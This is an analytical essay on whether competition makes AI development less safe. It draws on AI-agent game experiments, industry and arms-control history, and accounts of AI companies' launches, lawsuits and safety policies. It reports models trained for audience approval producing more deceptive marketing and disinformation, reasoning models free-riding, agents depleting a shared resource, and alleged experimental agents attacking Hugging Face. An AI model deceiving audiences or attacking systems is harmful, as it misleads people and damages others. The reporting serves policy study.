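Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies. The formal models give different answers on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, and this experiment can't show which is right, because adding companies also changed the payoff for each choice. If *k* of *N* companies choose Safe in a round, let *D* = *k* + 1.5(*N* − *k*). Each Safe company then earns 4/*D* − 1 points and each Unsafe one earns 6/*D*. Two Safe companies earn 1 point each, but five Safe companies lose 0.2 points each, while five Unsafe ones earn 0.8. With five companies, choosing Safe therefore lost points in every round, apart from any pressure to keep up with rivals.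 There were also only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

When the prompt did not mention the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of rounds when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described a bold executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect this is the same problem as in the human data, where the most reckless players are in front because they have been reckless. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly changed with its position.

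### When the harm is shared

Experiments on common resources come closer to the shared danger that the race game leaves out. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues had groups of AI agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. The agents could talk to each other, and each month they decided how much to catch. The remaining fish then doubled in number, up to the most the lake could hold. Five agents sharing 100 tonnes of fish could each take 10 tonnes every month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes would grow back to 100. If each took 20 tonnes, none would be left after the first month.

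Most of the models fished the lake until it was empty. Only the most capable ones kept the fish stock going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did much better when they could communicate, and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they were about to. Much of the failure came from not working out how a catch would affect the group in the long term, a mistake rather than a deliberate choice to put themselves first.

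Better reasoning would solve that problem, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, suggests that it may create another. In their game, agents could pay into a common pot that benefited the whole group, or keep their money and still benefit from what the others paid in. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, had more trouble cooperating than some ordinary chat models, which kept contributing a lot. Good reasoning about an agent's own payoff will show that it can gain by free-riding. All these models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the two kinds of failure than about how often today's agents would fail.

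### Training models to win an audience

Competition can also affect AI systems through training, because a company whose model writes advertisements will want the version that sells the most. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how such training affects honesty. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. They told the models to stay truthful.

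A model wrote two versions of a message about each product, candidate or article. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and picked one. El and Zou trained the model on the version most of them picked. In a second form of training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages the trained and untrained models wrote about new products, candidates and articles.

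These results are for the second form of training. Deception here means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
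| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases and fell in the sixth. The rise was largest for Qwen on social media, where deceptive posts almost tripled, from 17 in a thousand to 48. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose only from 23 in a thousand to 26. Campaign statements also became more populist, and more of the social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour.

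The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but each pair combines figures from different training runs. The results are similar when both figures in a pair come from the same run. Llama gained 5.9 percentage points in sales with 14% more misrepresentation, and 4.9 points in elections with 26% more disinformation.

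Many of the falsehoods were small. One product description did not specify the material of a watch case, and the trained model's pitch described the case as soft, flexible silicone. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. The simulated audience saw only the finished messages, so it could not tell which details were invented, and the model was not penalized for inventing them.

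El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by features such as age, education and income instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. But disinformation in elections did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly, so some of the effect depends on how the experimenter describes the audience.

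They also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This confirms that what appeals to a simulated customer can appeal to a real one. The test didn't measure whether people would buy from the same seller again after learning that the case was not silicone. Real customers can return goods and write bad reviews, and El and Zou accept that training on feedback from real users, who can know things the message leaves out, might produce less deception.

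The experiment is less closely tied to rivalry between companies than the paper's talk of a race to the bottom suggests. During training, the two messages that competed for the audience's approval came from the same model. A monopolist that trained its model to sell as much as possible could use the same procedure and would presumably get the same result. El and Zou show that rewarding a model for persuading people can make it less honest. Competition matters if it makes companies more willing to train models this way, or less able to afford an honest model that sells less, but El and Zou tested neither possibility.

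Suppliers can still limit what their models are trained to do. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's own models on the election task, the company's system rejected the job because of its political content. It did not block the sales or social media tasks. But anyone can train an open-weight model without asking its maker, as El and Zou did for their main experiments.

### Intelligence Rising

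Role-play can include much that these experiments leave out, such as bargaining between governments and companies. Since 2019, a group of academics has been developing Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which people use cards and dice to act out the future of AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented the project as support for the fear that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

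*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from 2020 to 2024, in which players took the roles of governments and AI companies. It draws on the experience of the facilitators who ran them. In the games, AI races tended to make the world less stable, and international cooperation was crucial for reducing the risk of catastrophe. Governments and companies also struggled to align their interests.

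The designers wrote the rules of these sessions so that companies race ahead unless governments act, so a company team that races is partly doing what the designers intended. The harm that races did is therefore less striking than it would be if the players had been free to choose whether to compete. The sessions give better evidence about what the players did with the choices they had, such as whether those in government saw the danger in time and managed to agree on a response.

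The facilitators' observations are also patterns noticed over several years, and they cannot be turned into a rate at which races end badly. Even an exact count of bad endings would reflect the game's rules more than the real world. For example, if the designers decide that a reckless launch causes a disaster whenever a die shows one or two, about a third of reckless launches will end in disaster, however wise or foolish the players are.

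A randomised experiment partly avoids this problem by comparing groups that differ only by chance and in the one condition under study. For instance, the organisers of a game like this could draw lots to decide which 20 of 40 groups may inspect each other's AI projects. If 15 of the groups with inspections delayed a risky launch and only 5 of the others did, the inspections would be the likely cause, because all the groups played under the same slanted rules. The 43 sessions were not set up this way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as a way of exploring scenarios, and it suits that purpose better. Players can try an alliance or a betrayal that nobody thought to put in a payoff table, and researchers can then test whether it matters.

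## Evidence from other industries and past arms races

Economists have measured how competition affects the quality of work done by scientists, garage owners and hospital managers, who have careers and incomes at stake, whereas people in experiments usually play for a few pounds. These studies provide evidence about racing, but not about who captures the gains.

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores to test whether scientists do worse work when they expect rivals.

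They couldn't observe how much competition a team expected, so they estimated how attractive each protein had looked beforehand. They used features such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with proteins at the 10th. Teams raced each other on about 10% of the more attractive proteins and 6% of the less attractive ones. Projects typically took 1.8 years, but teams finished the more attractive proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that drop would take an average structure into the bottom quarter.

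Adjusting for molecule size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the effect by only about a tenth, which is evidence against the explanation that important proteins are simply harder to solve. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to map as many proteins as possible and published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. These groups spent more time on attractive proteins than on others, and the quality of their work fell much less. The difference between the two kinds of team suggests that competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein regard as a conservative estimate.

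They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on the same problem said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that they probably had no rival. The biologists who imagined a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers.

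The reward for winning was moderate. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), projects that came second were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and the papers received 21% fewer citations. So people may rush even when second place is worth having, at least if they lose little by rushing. They rushed even though the quality scores were public, because being first still brought more credit.

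Other teams later redid many of the poor structures, and most of the lost quality eventually came back. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI company can similarly fix a faulty product in the next version, but it can't undo an accident that kills people.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a garage that loses a customer also loses years of repair work.

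Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. As about 7% of cars failed, a garage with one more rival passed roughly one in every hundred cars that it would otherwise have failed. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Nearby rivals also made little difference to the results for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched garages. New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. This suggests that garages were lenient because they feared losing customers.

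The effect in New York is small, but it may be larger elsewhere. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area and about half of the areas have only one. It uses data from more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a new competitor arrived, the emissions pass rate at existing firms rose by about 5 percentage points from an average of 90%, so they rejected about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution near monitoring stations rose by about 20%.

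The change was largest where a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little. Barahona and colleagues think most American garages already had enough competitors to be lenient, so one more hardly mattered. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found almost no effect. Their results partly support Polborn's model, in which the step from one developer to two is the most dangerous.

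Two competing car-testing firms in Chile share the same pool of drivers whether both are honest or both are lenient, and a lenient firm risks losing its licence. Both should therefore prefer that everyone be honest, yet firms became lenient as soon as there were two of them. To fix this, Barahona and colleagues favour having a single firm in each area, chosen by auction. A single AI developer would also have no rival to race, but it would be in a much better position to keep the gains and the power for itself. A car-testing monopoly is less worrying because the state caps its price and can give the contract to another firm.

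The garages are more like AI evaluators than AI developers. If companies can choose who assesses their models, and strict assessors lose contracts, competition between assessors could make them all lenient.

### Hospitals that improved

Competition among English hospitals seems to have had the opposite effect. From 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose between at least four hospitals, and from 2008 they could choose any qualified one. The National Health Service (NHS) paid a fixed price per patient, so a hospital could attract more patients only by being better or more convenient. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that after the reform, deaths from heart attacks fell faster where hospitals had more competitors. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) also found larger falls at hospitals that faced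 more competition.

In the 1990s, hospitals in the same health service had competed mainly on price, and buyers had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that this competition made heart-attack care worse but shortened waiting times. They concluded that hospitals had cut unmeasured aspects of quality to improve waiting times, which were visible to everyone. Carol Propper co-wrote both this study and the favourable one of 2013, so the researchers' opinions of markets probably don't explain the different results.

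The benefit is less certain than the first studies suggested. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) used data for more years and found that the reform cut the death rate after hip fractures by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%. The effects on heart attacks and strokes were not statistically significant. People having a heart attack don't choose their hospital, so the reform could have helped them only if competition for planned operations improved hospitals as a whole. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (Timofeyev, Goldenova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 recent European studies. Eight found that competition went with better care, one found that it went with worse care, and five had mixed results or found no link.

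Fixed prices alone can't explain why hospitals improved, because New York's garages had fixed prices too. What matters more is what customers want and who suffers when quality is poor:

| Case | What brought customers or credit | Who suffers from poor quality | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Low prices and short waits | Patients, who had little information | Shorter waits, more heart-attack deaths |
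| English hospitals after 2006 | Better care | Patients, who had more information | Fewer deaths in some groups |
| Emissions tests | A pass | Everyone who breathes the air | More polluting cars passed |
| Protein structures | Being first | Scientists who later need the structure | Faster and poorer work |

The Chilean study also covered safety inspections, which check for faults such as bad brakes. Firms passed more unsafe cars when they had competitors, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. Drivers may have noticed and repaired the faults because their own safety was at risk. Accidents have many other causes, though, so the study could have missed a small effect.

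Like bad hospital care, AI failures that customers notice, such as deleted files, should become rarer with competition. But when an AI helps a customer build a weapon, the customer may be satisfied while other people are harmed, as when an inspector passes a car that pollutes too much. More competition could make this kind of failure more common unless the law makes the company pay for the harm.

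### The missile gap

States also compete without reliable information about each other. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and weeks later the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union had a dangerous and growing lead, and belief in this "missile gap" influenced the very close presidential election of 1960.

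The belief rested on forecasts. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* gives a range of 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961, and the head of air force intelligence expected a number near the top of that range. The Soviet Union had four. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates reasonable but wrong, and says they shaped policy under Eisenhower and Kennedy until aerial and satellite photographs corrected them. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* recounts that in January 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, looked through satellite photographs with a deputy who firmly believed in the gap. They found no Soviet launchers, though the launchers were large and should have been easy to see.

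In a 1968 talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA said that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. It blamed the impression that Soviet successes in rocketry had made on officials and the public. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but a dramatic demonstration does make a high forecast easier to believe, and a rival's release of an impressive AI model may have the same effect.

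The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles helped start the American build-up, but it can't explain all of it. The United States built most of its long-range missiles after it learned the truth in 1961, when it already had budgets, factories and military plans that did not depend on the mistake. Correcting a false belief about a rival may therefore do much more good before the spending starts than after.

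In one respect, AI developers know more about each other than the Cold War superpowers did. Private companies sell their models, so a rival can test the latest public one within hours, whereas Americans couldn't buy Soviet missiles to test. Unreleased models are harder to assess, because satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the computers are doing or how good the results are.

The American mistake also lasted about four years. If the leading AI companies are only months apart, a false belief that lasted even one year could influence a whole round of decisions about safety. AI companies also use their newest models to help build the next ones, whereas a missile can sit in its silo for decades. Waiting to see what a rival has built may therefore be a greater disadvantage in AI than it was with missiles.

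### The Biological Weapons Convention

If rivals can misjudge each other so badly, promises that nobody can check are likely to be fragile. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

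The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research on vaccines and drugs but secretly worked on weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other countries could not prove otherwise. The truth came out slowly, after a senior scientist defected in 1989 and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

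The case shows that a major power can break an unverified treaty on a huge scale and get away with it for nearly two decades. Inspections might not have stopped the programme, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. When other countries proposed an inspection system in 2001, the United States rejected it, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose military and commercial secrets.

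Not every country cheated, despite the lack of inspections. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because it saw little military use for them when it already had nuclear weapons. A country that doesn't much want a weapon can give it up without much assurance that others will do the same. Governments and companies want advanced AI far more, so an unverified promise to hold back would be harder to keep.

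AI has the same dual-use problem, since the chips used to train a model to design medicines can also train one to attack computer networks. But training a frontier model takes large amounts of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than a laboratory. Training will become easier to hide if developers learn to get the same results with less computing power, or to spread the work over many small sites. Detecting training also doesn't help much once a model exists, because a thief can copy it onto a few drives.

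Private companies may find it harder to keep such a secret than the Soviet state did, because their employees change jobs, talk to journalists and can sue. But AI moves so fast that a company or government might gain the advantage it wanted by hiding a project for one year rather than 17. A treaty on AI would therefore need ways to detect cheating quickly, which is why verification is central to many current proposals.

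Work on biological weapons is also hard to distinguish from work on defending against them. The convention permits work for protective purposes, and a scientist who studies how an agent spreads may learn the same things whether the aim is attack or defense. AI safety researchers face a similar difficulty, because they sometimes have to build a model with a dangerous ability to study it.

### The Montreal Protocol

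The most encouraging precedent is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the protocol to halve production of the main CFCs, and they soon strengthened this to a complete phase-out. Every country has now joined, and production of the substances the treaty controls has fallen by about 99%.

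Companies could give up CFCs because they could sell substitutes instead. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply and was well placed to develop them. It had resisted regulation for years, but a worldwide phase-out would create a market for the new chemicals and stop rivals from undercutting them with cheap CFCs. A few companies made most of the supply, so governments also had few factories to watch.

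To discourage countries from staying out, the Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading CFCs with non-members. A country that refused to join therefore risked losing its suppliers and customers. Developing countries got extra time to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

The payoffs were also unusually favourable. American government economists calculated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did the same, because it would prevent so many skin cancers. Acting alone was worth a great deal to the United States in 1987, whereas the payoff tables used for AI companies assign no value to being careful alone. The Montreal Protocol is therefore poor evidence that countries can escape a prisoner's dilemma, though the trade measures did change the payoffs for countries with less to gain.

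Cheating still happened. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Instruments in other countries could detect the gas even if the factories were hidden, but a secret AI training run leaves no similar trace in the air.

AI resembles CFCs in having few leading producers, and it also depends on a small number of companies that make advanced chips. Governments could use access to those chips as the Montreal Protocol used access to CFCs. Controlling production was enough for CFCs because manufacturers needed new supplies of the gas, but companies can copy a finished AI model at almost no cost, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public. A limit on AI production would therefore have to take effect before training finished,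 or at least before the model spread.

Finding substitutes is a bigger problem. Chemists can define a CFC exactly and test whether another gas cools a refrigerator as well, but nobody has an equally clear definition of a dangerous AI model. The abilities that make a model dangerous are also often the ones that make it useful. Specialised systems could replace general ones for some jobs, such as predicting protein shapes, but a company that wants a machine that can do any office job will not see them as a substitute. The Montreal Protocol also came 13 years after the first scientific warning, which would be a very long time in AI.

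### How the choice of cases affects the answer

A few vivid historical cases are a poor guide to how often restraint works, because people usually choose an analogy when they already know how it ended and what they want it to illustrate. Someone can cite the Soviet anthrax programme to argue that countries can't cooperate on AI, or the ozone layer to argue that they can.

The treaties also differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The ozone treaty covered chemicals that had substitutes and few producers, it included trade measures, and cheating could be detected in the air. The biological weapons treaty had no trade measures and no reliable way to detect cheating, and it dealt with secret military programmes instead of products for sale. Four features that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and two treaties cover at most two. A fairer test would list all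 attempts to restrain dangerous technologies before looking at the results, then compare the success rates of attempts with and without each feature.

Even a complete list of recorded cases would leave some out. Historians write more about arms races than about weapons that two governments quietly decided not to build. If an arms race had destroyed humanity, no historians would be left to record it, so the absence of such a disaster from the record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

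The studies of quality avoid part of this problem because they compare thousands of cases within one industry, but researchers still have to choose the industry. Hill and Stein picked structural biology partly because its quality can be measured objectively, and the emissions studies relied on detailed official records. AI companies have no comparable measure of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, so a company could cut corners on that risk without economists or customers being able to measure the change.

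## How AI companies have behaved under competition

Without such a measure, the evidence about AI companies comes from individual launches, policies and lawsuits. A case is strong evidence of racing if a company shortened or dropped a safety step, a rival had just made a move or was about to, and documents or testimony link the two. A rival's launch close to a shortened test proves little by itself, because launches are so frequent. If a company has four rivals and each launches something major every 60 days, a random date has a nearly 40% chance of falling in the week before a rival's launch.

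### Google's answer to ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it made things up and could give offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two months later, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to reconsider how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. In April, Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. Google said that senior leaders had approved a limited experiment.

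This case has all three parts, though the evidence for the link comes from leaks. Google also had a commercial reason for its earlier caution, since a chatbot could draw people away from the search pages where Google sells advertising. ChatGPT may therefore have ended a restraint that depended on Google having no serious rival.

### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. The Washington Post reported in July that, according to three people, some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers finished in a single week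 despite complaints from employees.

OpenAI did not dispute that the tests took a single week. A member of the team that ran them said a week was enough, but called the timing "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, pointed out that it had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work, and promised more time in future.

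The Post's account doesn't mention Google's conference, but The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that executives wanted to launch before it and that staff had nine days to do more testing than they had first planned. The Journal also reported that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its published assessment, OpenAI rated persuasion as a borderline medium risk, and its rules permitted release at that level.

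Lawsuits have since made stronger claims. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, lawyers for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI originally planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. They allege that Sam Altman moved the launch up to 13 May after learning of Google's plans, which cut months of planned testing to one week. They also say he personally overruled staff who asked for more time. Florida's attorney general made similar claims in June 2026, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. That same month, lawyers in Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* also alleged that OpenAI feared it was falling behind.

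The remark about the launch party appears in the Raine complaint, the Carrier complaint and Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), but all three repeat the words of one anonymous person in the Post's article, so they are not independent evidence. Adam's father, Raine (2025), told a Senate committee that public reporting confirmed both the loss of months of testing and the aim of beating Google. The Post's account supports the claim of a single week of testing, but not the claim that months were lost.

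Some of the other testimony is also weaker than it looks. The Raine complaint quotes a former research engineer, William Saunders, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, and presents this as something he revealed after the launch, but he had resigned three months before it, in February. The family's lawyers also say they expect to show that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left because of GPT-4o. OpenAI announced his resignation the day after the launch, but he had been absent since November 2023, when he voted to remove Altman and then changed his mind. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, is a better witness. He resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing the company's priorities in general, not its reason for choosing the launch date.

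In court, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death and argued that he had misused the chatbot. The family's lawyer replied that the company had not addressed the claim that it rushed the launch, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reported.

The GPT-4o case has all three parts, but the evidence for them is not equally strong. Both sides agree that testing was compressed, and anyone can check the date of Google's conference. The link between the two rests on anonymous sources and allegations by people who are suing. Internal messages about why OpenAI chose 13 May would be much better evidence, and a court can order a company to produce them.

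### Testing times and late safety documents

OpenAI's promise of more time for testing doesn't seem to have lasted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, had less than a week. People who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition, but did not tie the change to any one rival's launch.

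OpenAI's explanation was that it had made testing more efficient. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published a few days after the report, the company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and was building automated tests to keep up. This is a reasonable answer for known dangers, because a computer can ask a model a thousand questions about pathogens in an afternoon and repeat them after every update. Automation helps less with finding dangers nobody has thought of, which depends more on skilled people having time to explore.

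In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to publish safety findings "with each frontier model release". One day earlier, it had released GPT-4.1 without such a document, saying that the model was not a frontier model, so the promise depends on what OpenAI counts as frontier. The *GPT-4o System Card*, the main public account of that model's testing, came out in August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. Google published its first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025, and described the early release as experimental. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model's safety document in August.

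A missing document doesn't prove that a company skipped a test, because the company may have finished the test on time and written it up late. But if the results come out only after millions of people have the model, outsiders can't find a mistake in time. None of these cases includes evidence that a rival caused the delay.

The lawsuits of autumn 2026 also fail to show that competition caused OpenAI's behavior. In October, eight state attorneys general accused the company of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their main charge, however, is that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its products were. California sued in November, after OpenAI's experimental agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that OpenAI had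 "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In the opening of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California blames the company's internal culture and accuses it of breaking its own policies, without naming a rival. If true, the allegations prove negligence, but a company can want to grow quickly without pressure from rivals.

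### What safety policies say about rivals

Some companies have written down what they would do if a rival were less careful. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has said that OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

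OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected system would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could lower it. Whether this is right depends on how much the risks from the two companies' systems overlap. Suppose a rival's model creates a 10% chance that terrorists will cause a catastrophe. If they would use whichever model is available, a second unprotected model hardly changes that chance, and strict safeguards at OpenAI achieve little. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, two such models, each with a separate 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, give a combined risk of 19%. OpenAI would then nearly double the danger by relaxing its safeguards. The clause therefore makes sense for many kinds of misuse but very little sense for loss of control. OpenAI applies it to every category of danger that the framework tracks, including AI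 that improves itself, and relies on its own judgement of overall risk to tell the two situations apart.

The clause has an advantage over an unwritten habit of matching rivals because it applies only after a rival has acted, whereas the race argument is mostly about fear of what a rival might do. Under the clause, an upcoming Google conference could not have justified hurrying GPT-4o.

The clause could still lead to a large fall in standards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI is at 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 40. OpenAI could then drop to 41. If every company had the same clause and measured accurately, none would go below the first offender, but all could end up close to it, much as the least restrained player sets the level in Polborn's model. Companies probably overrate their own safeguards, though. If each does so by five points, a company that thinks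 it is at 41 is really at 36, and its rivals can use that as a reason to go lower.

Outsiders might also struggle to tell whether OpenAI had quietly used the clause, because it is hard to notice a company lowering a standard that it never stated exactly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 version better organised than the old one but objects that its sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

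OpenAI later published a second policy to meet new laws in California and the European Union. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce them enough. The rule makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless. OpenAI says it will keep using the older framework, including its clause about rivals, for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

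When first published in September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. By October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge how serious the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

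In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause development. Its revised policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only under narrower conditions, including that it is in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly.

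This is one of the clearest cases on record, because the company dropped a safety commitment and named competition as a reason. That explanation deserves some suspicion, since rivals are a convenient excuse. The competitive pressure came from rivals' general progress, not a particular launch.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry. The company reasoned that these measures would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted something similar, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did.

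The three policies would work very differently in a stag hunt. A promise to be careful unless a rival is caught being reckless is a sensible way to play that game, and it may reassure the other companies. OpenAI's clause on misuse is close to this kind of promise. A promise to be careful only once everyone else is careful can leave all the companies waiting for each other, and a single holdout is enough to excuse the rest. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to this second kind. Anthropic's condition makes sense in that a leader is best placed to wait, as the models of leaders and laggards suggest, but Anthropic's own managers decide whether it is in the lead.

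### Audits of voluntary promises

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and others joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 of these companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments and applied it to what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

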